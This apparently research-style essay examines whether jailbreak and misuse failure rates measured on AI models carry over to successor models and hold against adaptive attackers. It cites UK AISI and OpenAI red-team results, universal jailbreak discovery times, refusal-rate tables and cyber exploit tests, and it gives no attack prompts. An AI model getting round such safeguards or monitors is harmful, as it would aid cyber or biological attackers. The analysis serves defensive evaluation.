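The best evidence for estimating w comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot, in July 2026, shortly before the company released the model's weights. In one test the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In another it had to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in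 the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome in the exploit test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | Kimi K3 as a share of the closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 | 14% to 17% |
| Flaws exploited for arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0% |

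Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the tests, so the comparison, like w, concerns what an attacker could do after getting past them.

The answer depends on which result best represents harm. If an attacker does damage in proportion to the steps completed, w is about 60%, and the displacement in the worked example increases overall harm. If only complete attacks do damage, w is around 15%, which is below the break-even point when half of the displaced attackers succeed and slightly above it when all of them do. If the harm requires arbitrary code execution, w could be close to zero, in which case the stronger safeguard prevents nearly as much harm as its developer claims.

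These ratios are imprecise. One complete attack in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 45% at 95% confidence. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model might do worse against a real company. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

A single value of w also hides large differences between tasks. A scammer who needs messages translated may lose almost nothing by moving to an older model, so w is near one. An attacker who needs exploits that only the newest closed models can write may lose nearly everything, but only until an open-weight model catches up. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a developer who calculated in July that displacement was harmless would need to check again by winter. UK AISI cautions that the past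 lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

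## Can a failure rate measured on one model be carried over to the next?

Attackers who stay with one developer soon face a different model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer that spends a few months counting a model's failures has already replaced that model by the time it finishes. The best evidence on how much of the count still applies to the newer model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested leading models since November 2023, and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

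### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also includes the two break-ins Davies described, which took ten minutes and over seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse and ended with a universal jailbreak, but for the later system the expert had to invent a new jailbreak, and this took about 40 times as long.

The two attacks worked about equally well once the expert had found them, so an attacker who already had the right jailbreak would have seen a similar failure rate on both systems. The 40-fold difference is in the time it took to find the jailbreak. How much the extra time lowers the failure rate in real use depends on how many attackers would spend seven hours on it, and how many could copy the result from someone who had.

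Each time is also a single observation. Suppose the time to find a jailbreak is exponentially distributed, as it would be with a constant hazard rate. If two systems were equally hard to break, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first (420 minutes against 10) in about one of every 43 comparisons. The 95% range for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than an exponential distribution implies, so the later system very likely was harder to break, but the 40-fold estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

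The UK government announced the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". UK AISI doesn't name the two leading systems it compares, and they may not be successive models from one company. If they came from different companies, part of the gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than between generations.

Systems of about the same age can differ widely. UK AISI found that some recent ones fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Davies reports that a single model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold gap. Davies also puts open-weight models at about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. These ratios come from very few systems, since the comparison of categories uses one model and UK AISI's comparison of providers uses two. They are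 still a reason not to carry a failure rate for biological misuse over to cyber misuse of the same model, let alone to its successor. Even within one category, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Capability seems to be a weak predictor of how hard a model is to break, so it gives a developer little basis for adjusting an old failure rate to fit a new model. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on AI agents. Differences in GPQA score accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is a correlation of about 0.3, which is hard to estimate precisely from a small sample. With 20 models, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, but even a correlation of 0.66 would leave more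 than half of the variation unexplained. The test also replayed selected attacks, so it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one.

UK AISI thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building and testing it. If so, forecasting the next model's failure rate would require knowing how much effort the developer plans to put in, and records of past failures don't contain that information.

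One result did carry over, as UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system where it looked for one. It had studied more than 30 systems by the time it reported this, but its chapter on safeguards gives no count of those it tried to jailbreak.

### OpenAI's releases in 2026

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI did not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier version.

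The six hours is hard to compare directly with the seven from 2025, because the earlier test concerned biology, which companies defended much better than other areas at the time. The similar numbers could reflect a large improvement in cyber safeguards, a more skilled team, or both.

UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI improved them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its monitoring model and the labels its classifiers gave each message. Real attackers can't see any of this, so they would probably need longer.

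The newer GPT-6 Astra did far better on a different kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models refused a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. The confidence intervals suggest a few hundred prompts per category. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The table shows the refusal rates as failure rates.

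| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Cyber | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% |

These failure rates are for the model alone. In the actual service, classifiers and monitors stop many of the answers the model would give.

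GPT-5.5's failure rates would have predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's to within a factor of 1.2 in every category, partly because rates near 90% have little room to rise. Even so, the share of high-risk biology attempts that the model refused halved, from 11.5% to 5.8%. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates to predict Astra's two months later would have given figures 5 to 50 times too high. OpenAI had introduced new methods for training Astra to resist jailbreaks, and the first comparison could not have shown how much those methods would change the rates.

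### The safeguard changes with the model

A new model often comes with a different combination of protections. On OpenAI's ordinary tests, GPT-5.6 Sol by itself had a 5.7% failure rate on severe biology requests, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. The system around it became much stricter, however. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, including some from harmless users. For Astra, OpenAI then put more of its effort into the model's own refusals. The measured failure rate could therefore rise or fall between models depending on which layer the tester measured.

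Some safeguard layers can't be reused unchanged on a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the first OpenAI models with activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. Internal activity differs between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. A new model's classifier therefore starts with no failure record, even though it has the same name and purpose as the old one.

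The biosecurity organization SecureBio has a benchmark that asks models to help get around the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request, even with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the new model that refused only 2.1% under the same conditions. The failure rate was therefore nearly 98% for this variant, compared with 0% for the earlier models.

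SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on October 30, and an updated variant refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, all variants had always refused. On this benchmark, the failure rate of the complete system carried over from one model to the next, but the rate for one of its layers did not. The difference would have mattered to anyone who got past the classifiers or had OpenAI's permission to use a model without them.

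Jailbreak resistance also fell elsewhere in GPT-6.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays that OpenAI adjusted the boundary for refusing high-risk requests after seeing resistance decline in both new models. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is at least as hard to jailbreak as the old one.

Safeguards also change between releases. During the 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly weekly as one side attacked and the other patched. Four private red teams began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before launch, and OpenAI made changes in response over that period. The failures from those weeks therefore came from a series of slightly different systems. IEC requires the version to stay the same, so only tests on the final version would count.

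Even a model's name may not identify a single system. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but people using its coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions, so OpenAI had to distinguish the versions by month. A monthly failure rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have mixed two models, in proportions that depended on how many people used each product.

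### Tests built from old attacks

The 91.5% was measured on prompts from programs that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that low scores for the earlier models are therefore expected. This choice of prompts may also make the new model look better than it is.

Suppose that two models each fail against 10% of all possible attacks, and that an attack's success on one has no bearing on its success on the other. A tester collects 1,000 attacks that beat the old model and tries them on the new one. About 100 succeed, so the new model has a failure rate of about 10% on this test and the old model has one of 100%, although they are equally safe. If the tester had collected attacks that beat the new model, the scores would have been reversed.

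The actual effect must be weaker, because the set included attacks that failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59% of the cyber prompts. OpenAI also took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used to train Astra. This guards against Astra merely recognizing attacks from its training, but Astra still has the advantage of facing attacks designed for another model.

Other evidence suggests that much of Astra's improvement is real. Astra also did better than earlier models in OpenAI's adaptive test. That test puts older models at less of a disadvantage because the attackers adapt to whichever model they are attacking, and OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training. SecureBio also tested the safeguarded versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own collection of hazardous biology requests. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of them, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6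 Sol.

That is a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's jailbreak test for severe biology gives a factor of 50. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the choice of prompts. SecureBio's requests aren't jailbreaks, and OpenAI's policy may allow some answers that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. But a developer who wants to scale down last year's misuse figures for the new model would have to choose between 2 and 50, and neither test was designed to show which factor to use.

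Failure rates can differ even more between two tests of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5.7% on OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology requests and 89.7% on the jailbreak test with almost the same label. The ordinary test came partly from red-teaming exercises and real conversations, while the jailbreak test consisted entirely of prompts meant to defeat earlier models. If a developer measured one model with the first test and its successor with the second, the difference in failure rates would mostly reflect the change of test.

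### Fixes for attacks already found

Developers fix the jailbreaks that testers report, then test whether the fixes worked. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of security work, under the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without one. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

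The 0% applies only to one attack, which the developer knew about when it made the changes. It would be a mistake to treat it as the new safeguard's failure rate, since the next attacker will probably use a different one. In UK AISI's rounds of testing on the same model, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, yet UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also thinks that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and it kept the automated search running after launch.

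How much a fix helps depends on how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose a safeguard has 100 jailbreaks that experts could find, each equally likely to turn up in any hour of work, and that finding the first takes six hours on average. After the developer has fixed five, finding the next takes 6 × 100/95, or about 6.3 hours. If the safeguard had only six jailbreaks and the first still took six hours to find, the same five fixes would leave one, which would take 36 hours to find on average. Software engineers have long used models like this to estimate how many bugs are left in a program.

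UK AISI found jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, which is more likely if many undiscovered jailbreaks remained than if few did. The fixes may also have been narrow, so that a small variation counted as a new jailbreak, or the experts may have got faster as they learned the system. In all of these cases, the developer has fixed a growing number of jailbreaks but has little evidence that the next one will be harder to find.

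OpenAI also tested Astra separately on old and new attacks. Cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, the benchmark OpenAI used, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. When OpenAI searched for new kinds of attack, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it then took measures against those too. A developer who reran only the old jailbreaks would have found no failures.

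Four private red teams found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which is more reassuring because they were free to try new attacks. But the criteria and what the testers could see of the safeguards had changed since GPT-5.6, so we can't easily tell how much of the difference came from Astra. OpenAI's figures for automated testing aren't comparable either. The 200,000 GPU-hours it reports for Astra cover one part of the work and count only the computing used by the model under attack, and OpenAI had better attacking programs by then.

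### What may still carry over

A developer still knows something about how a new model will fail. If the attacks and training methods stay roughly the same, failure rates may too, as they did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the fixed jailbreak test. But the prompts in that test targeted earlier GPT models in general, which may have made the two scores more similar. Old attacks are still useful for testing a new model, because any that work set a minimum for what attackers can do on the first day.

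A failure rate is more likely to carry over for a separate monitor that reads the conversation than for a classifier tied to one model's internal activity. OpenAI uses a second AI model to check whether an answer is dangerous, and reports that in offline tests this monitor worked about as well for GPT-5.6 and Astra as it had for GPT-5.5. If it caught 80% of harmful cyber exchanges on the last model, 80% is a reasonable first guess for the next. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models it released in September, the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

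The guess could still be wrong if the new model writes differently or can follow exchanges that the monitor can't. The developer would also have to test the monitor and the new model together.

Using the same testers makes it easier to compare failure rates across models. Several of OpenAI's outside red teams have worked on a series of its models, so they don't have to learn the system from scratch each time. But they also get better at attacking, which can hide an improvement in the safeguard. If one team attacked the old and new models in the same month with the same budget, its skill would be nearly constant, and the ratio between the two results would be more informative than either result alone.

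OpenAI has gone furthest toward carrying over a failure rate for ordinary use. It takes past conversations with the old model, has the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and counts how many of the new answers break OpenAI's rules. This keeps the operational profile fixed while changing the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 conversations and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. It also tested the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers. The estimated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, and the differences were mostly consistent with chance.

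This result is impressive for such low rates, but it tests the simulation, not the forecast for a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method. It also warns that people's conversations change over time.

Attackers would make that drift much worse. The simulation replaces only the last answer, so all the earlier user messages were written to the old model. A refusal by the new model counts as a success and ends the simulation, but a real attacker would try something else. OpenAI also used only conversations from users who let it use them to improve its models, and people planning serious harm are probably less likely to agree to that. The method could therefore accurately forecast how often ordinary users will see a harassing answer but be of very little use for predicting how often a determined attacker will get through.

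## Which frequency estimates do hold against attackers, and for how long?

Security companies, card issuers and insurers forecast attacks every day, even though attackers adapt. Some security companies publish the probability that attackers will use a given software flaw, card issuers score each payment for fraud, and insurers price the risk of break-ins over the next year. These forecasts can work because the total number of attacks by thousands of attackers often changes slowly enough to measure, even though one attacker's next move may be unpredictable, as long as the forecaster keeps measuring.

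### Thirty days ahead

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is probably the best-developed example. A special interest group at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, works on it. EPSS gives each flaw in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the model uses about 1,400 signals, updated daily, from exploit databases, dark web monitoring, threat reports and similar sources. It combines them with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

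Anyone with data on attacks can check these forecasts within a month. EPSS also doesn't depend on attackers behaving as they did last year, because many of its signals reflect what they are preparing now. If attackers turn to a new flaw, exploit code for it tends to appear, which raises the flaw's score. An AI developer could similarly estimate the chance that a prompt newly posted on a jailbreak forum will appear in its own logs within a month.

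The latest accuracy figures come from *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model. On data from May 4, 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, where a perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. A model scores higher when it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced version 3, measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and recall is the share of exploited flaws that the model flags. If the 2026 figures use the same measure, the score for random guessing equals the share of all flaws that attackers exploit, so 0.025 would mean about 8,000 of the 318,000 flaws that EPSS covers.

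By that measure version 5 is far better than guessing, but the measure tests only ranking, not calibration. Halving every probability would make every forecast too low without changing the score. Empirical Security reports that it also adjusted the probabilities to match observed exploitation more closely, but gives no figure for how closely they match.

The scores don't show how fast EPSS goes out of date either. Version 4, released in March 2025, was nearly 14 months old when version 5 beat it by 23%, but version 5 also had better methods. Version 3's score of 0.779 in 2023 came from different data, so the lower scores in 2026 are not evidence of decline. To measure aging, somebody would have to freeze one version and score it every month against the same kind of data.

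EPSS has other weaknesses. A member of its special interest group, writing for the coordination center CERT/CC, calls the process opaque and warns that the donated data and work behind it could stop at any time. Defenders who patch high-scoring flaws first may also make those flaws less worth attacking, so acting on a good forecast can make it less accurate. And EPSS scores only published flaws, so its 30-day forecasts come too late for flaws exploited on or before the day they are published. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found evidence of such early exploitation for 23% of the 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026.

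### A steady share of a growing total

In VulnCheck's figures, the share of new flaws that attackers exploit seems to have stayed at about 1.4% in 2026, even though the number of new flaws more than doubled. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws by November 13, 2026, compared with fewer than half as many in all of 2025, and that attackers had exploited 1,363 of them. According to VulnCheck, AI tools found most of the additional flaws.

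The share of recorded flaws that were exploited was steady only within 2026. In Garrity's figures, it fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 and recorded flaws rose by 45%, which implies that the share was about 1.8% in the previous six months.

A forecaster could have assumed from these records that either the monthly number of exploited flaws or their share of recorded flaws would stay the same. The table applies each assumption to two successive periods, using the figures from the period just before each one.

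| Period | Forecast if the number holds | Forecast if the share holds | Exploited flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2026 | 450 | About 650 | 495 |
| July to November 13, 2026 | About 370 | About 910 | 868 |

The first rule was much better in the first period and much worse in the second. A forecaster who chose the rule with the better record in June would have been off by more than a factor of two by November. The 868 is the difference between two VulnCheck figures, so part of the jump may come from changes in how VulnCheck finds or counts exploitation.

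There is no obvious reason for the share to stay at 1.4%, since the counts of recorded and exploited flaws depend on different things. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) attributes most of the newly recorded flaws to AI working through old code in widely used products. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) adds causes unrelated to attackers, such as organizations clearing backlogs of unrecorded flaws. More organizations can also issue CVE numbers now. Because the two counts have different causes, the website Zero Day Clock shows them side by side and never divides one by the other.

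The number of exploited flaws depends on what attackers need. In Hinton's (2026) *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, says that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones against many organizations. Garrity's data for early 2026 fit this explanation. About 200 flaws became known as exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, although attackers had far more new flaws to choose from.

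The share of flaws counted as exploited also depends on who is counting. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes attacks on eight flaws in medical-records software, observed on decoy systems that VulnCheck runs. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws includes all eight, but the equivalent catalogue from the US cybersecurity agency CISA includes none of them. Dontje reports that, by CISA's count, exploited flaws rose 37% in a year while recorded flaws rose 105%, so the exploited share fell by a third on that count.

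A growing total also pushes the share down for a while, because exploitation takes time. The median wait from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, so many flaws published in October will join the exploited list only in 2027, if at all. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that the timing of exploitation in 2025 was very similar to 2024, but the median wait then fell by a third within six months, from 120 days in 2025.

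The 1.4% is still useful for planning. A security team that learns of 1,000 new flaws can expect attackers to use about 14 of them, and probably not 140. The forecast seems to hold for a few months, as much by luck as because of any underlying regularity.

### How long a secret exploit lasts

Some frequency estimates describe how long individual exploits last, often over years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied more than 200 exploits, using data from 2002 to 2016. Each exploit used a flaw that was not publicly known when the exploit's maker first had it. On average, 6.9 years passed before the flaw became public. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

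These times are close to what a constant hazard rate would produce. An exponential distribution with a mean of 6.9 years has quartiles of 2.0 and 9.6 years and a median of 4.8. Someone with 100 such exploits could therefore expect to lose about 13 in the first year. The same figures are little help in predicting how long any one exploit will last, because half of all lifetimes fall outside the range from 1.5 to 9.5 years, and Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted whether it would be long-lived or short-lived.

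The sample came from a single private source, whose members may have been unusually good at picking durable flaws. Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends partly on extrapolation. An exploit also counts as alive until its flaw becomes public, even if another group has privately found it.

The bigger worry now is that the exploits come from a time when people did most of the searching. In 2026, AI models are searching the kind of old code where a flaw could go unnoticed for a decade. Lifetimes have probably shortened, though measuring by how much would take years of new data. Applying the 6.9-year figure to jailbreaks would be a mistake, including when estimating whether attackers gain by hoarding them, because a developer can patch a hosted model for every user at once.

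### Insurance and card fraud

Companies that lose money when their forecasts are wrong should know how long their forecasts stay accurate, but they seldom publish this. Hinton gives one hint from cyber insurance, where insurers often ask applicants how quickly they patch critical flaws. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, of which 85 were critical. A company that truthfully promised in May to fix every critical flaw within two weeks may no longer be able to keep that promise.

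An insurer that used that answer to set prices would have been relying on something whose meaning changed within five months. The answer became a worse guide to risk before a year of claims could reveal the change. This doesn't show that claims rose, and attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws when Microsoft published them. Insurers can tolerate such changes partly because they usually reprice policies every year and cap what they pay out.

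Card fraud gives faster feedback. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used more than 75 million transactions from three years to study detectors that must keep up with changing customers and fraudsters. Investigators can quickly check only a small number of suspicious payments. The bank learns about most other fraud later, when customers dispute a charge, and by then the fraudsters may have changed tactics. The researchers therefore treat recent results from investigators and older results from customers as separate sources of training data.

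Even a bank with millions of transactions therefore sees only some of its failures, and sees them late. It copes because it retrains its fraud models often and can afford to lose one stolen payment. An AI developer cannot use either business's experience to tell how long a frequency estimate will stay valid.

### Staying calibrated against an opponent

A mathematical result also seems to offer a much stronger guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of attack every day and then learns whether one happened. The forecaster is calibrated if attacks happen on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on.

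An opponent who can predict the forecast can always ruin its calibration by attacking every time the forecast probability of an attack is below 50%, and only then. The actual attack rate is then 100% on days with a low forecast and 0% on days with a high one.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but must decide before seeing the current random draw. The proof does not assume that attacks follow a stable process, or any process at all.

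A later, simpler version of the method shows why this works. The forecaster uses only round numbers such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records how often attacks happen on the days with each forecast. Suppose attacks have happened on 38% of the days with a 30% forecast and 32% of the days with a 40% forecast, so the first forecast has been too low and the second too high. Today the forecaster picks randomly between 30% and 40%. An attack would make the 30% record worse but improve the 40% record, and a quiet day would do the opposite. Because neither outcome worsens both records, the forecaster can set the odds of the draw so that the expected damage and improvement roughly cancel, whatever the opponent does.

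Such a pair of neighbors always exists unless some forecast is already right. The 0% forecast can never be too high and the 100% forecast can never be too low, so somewhere between them the records must switch from too low to too high. (A number the forecaster has never used counts as right until there is a record against it.)

However, calibration in this sense can be worthless. If an attacker strikes every second day, a forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Calibration is also slow to achieve, because the standard bound on the average error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds, and the forecaster has to learn the true outcome of every one.

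### A margin that corrects itself

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021), offers a more practical method. Conformal inference uses past errors to put a margin around a forecast, so that the truth falls outside the margin only a chosen share of the time. The usual version assumes that future data resemble past data. Gibbs and Candès drop that assumption and adjust the margin after every round.

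Suppose a developer sets a limit each evening on how many jailbreaks its monitors will find the next day, and wants the real number to exceed the limit on 10% of days. This target is a. The developer's current setting is a(t), and the limit is the level that a share 1 − a(t) of recent days stayed under. Let err(t) be 1 if day t exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The update rule is

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t))

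where g controls the size of each step. With g = 0.05 and a(t) = 0.1, a day over the limit lowers the setting to 0.055, which makes tomorrow's limit higher. A day within the limit raises the setting to 0.105, which makes tomorrow's limit slightly lower. Nine good days cancel one bad one, as they should for a 10% target.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Adding up the updates over T days gives

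average error − a = (a(1) − a(T+1)) / (gT)

The setting can't wander far. If it falls below 0, the developer uses an infinite limit, no error is possible and the setting rises again. Above 1, every day counts as an error, so the setting falls. It therefore always stays between −g and 1 + g, which means that

|average error − a| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT)

With g = 0.05, a starting value of 0.1 and 1,000 days, the right side is 0.95/50, or 0.019. The developer's limit will fail on 8.1% to 11.9% of days, even if an attacker who knows the rule chooses every day's number.

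But the attacker can still choose the days on which the limit fails. Suppose a group that causes most of the jailbreaks stops for 180 days. Each quiet day raises the setting by 0.005, so it climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the limit falls to almost zero. Then the group returns and causes more jailbreaks each day than the day before. Each failure lowers the setting by 0.045, so the limit can fail 23 days in a row before the setting drops below 0. Over the 203 days, the limit has failed 11% of the time, which is close to the target, but it has failed on every day since the group returned.

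The infinite limit is a further catch. On those days the developer's forecast is in effect that anything could happen, which counts as correct.

The guarantee is nearly useless when failures are rare. If the target and the starting value are both 0.1% and g is still 0.05, the bound takes about 21,000 rounds to shrink to the size of the target, or 57 years at one round a day. A larger g would shorten the wait but make the limit change more after each error.

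Late and hidden failures are worse still, because the rule can only correct for errors that somebody reports in time. Suppose a developer uses the same rule to set a classifier's strictness, aiming to let through 1% of harmful attempts. If reviewers notice one breach in ten, the rule will hold noticed breaches at about 1% of attempts while 10% of attempts succeed. If reviewers need 80 days to confirm a breach, the classifier's strictness today will be based on attacks from almost three months ago.

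### From 900 queries to 90,000

Small tests can miss rare failures. If 900 test queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.33%, which could mean 300 failures in 90,000 queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from the same 900 queries.

The researchers measure the probability that each query succeeds on any given attempt, rather than recording whether it succeeds once. A jailbreak that failed in the test might still work one time in 10,000. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest success probabilities, and those probabilities tend to follow a pattern. Let Q(n) be the success probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers found that −ln Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

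Suppose the top query in 100 succeeds one time in a million, and the top query in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the top query in 10,000 should succeed about one time in 460, and the top query in 100,000 about one time in 60. We can therefore forecast that failures will become common at scale from a test in which none occurred.

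Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the small test. They tried it on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, mostly by measuring how likely several Anthropic models were to write one specific harmful sentence. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the single most dangerous query, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

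The average error in those tests was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts erred in the dangerous direction, by being too low, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would work on more than half of attempts. This is impressive for events that the test never contained, but it is still a rough basis for a safety decision.

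All of this assumes that the larger set of queries comes from the same source as the small one. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real ones may change their queries in response to the model. If someone invents a jailbreak after the test, nobody can extrapolate its success rate from the 900 queries. The researchers suggest updating the forecast continuously from live traffic, which would make it less vulnerable to such changes, but only after the new queries start to arrive.

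### Where an AI developer could use them

Forecasters who succeed against attackers have many events to learn from. They forecast only a short time ahead, quickly find out how accurate they were, and update their estimates. They can also tolerate errors. If a new trick costs a card issuer $50 each time and works 1,000 times before the issuer retrains its fraud model, the issuer loses $50,000 and has 1,000 examples of the trick to train on.

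An AI developer faces similar conditions with some kinds of misuse. Many people try public jailbreaks on popular chatbots, most attempts do little harm, and staff can review a random sample of conversations within days. A developer could reasonably forecast the success rate of those jailbreaks for the next week, check the forecast a week later, and start a new record after every patch or new model. The forecast would hold for days or weeks, and staff could tell from the sampling when it had stopped working.

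Serious attempts to get AI help with a biological weapon are probably rare, the people behind them have good reason to hide, and the developer might learn of a success years later or not at all. A month without a known failure is therefore very weak evidence about the next month. Banks and EPSS stay accurate by re-estimating after each failure, but here that would mean waiting for the event the safeguard exists to prevent.

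## Can the probability of a deliberate attack be estimated from past attacks?

Bioterrorist attacks, like the rarest kinds of AI misuse, are so infrequent that analysts have almost no past cases to count, yet governments must decide which attacks to prepare for. In 2004 a US presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats regularly, and DHS completed its first assessment in 2006. Risk analysts then argued for about five years over whether a deliberate attack can have a probability the way a reactor accident does.

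### Attackers' choices as random events

DHS borrowed its method from safety studies of nuclear reactors. Analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever events could go more than one way, and give each branch a probability. For a reactor, the tree might branch on whether a pipe bursts, then on whether a pump starts. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that sequence.

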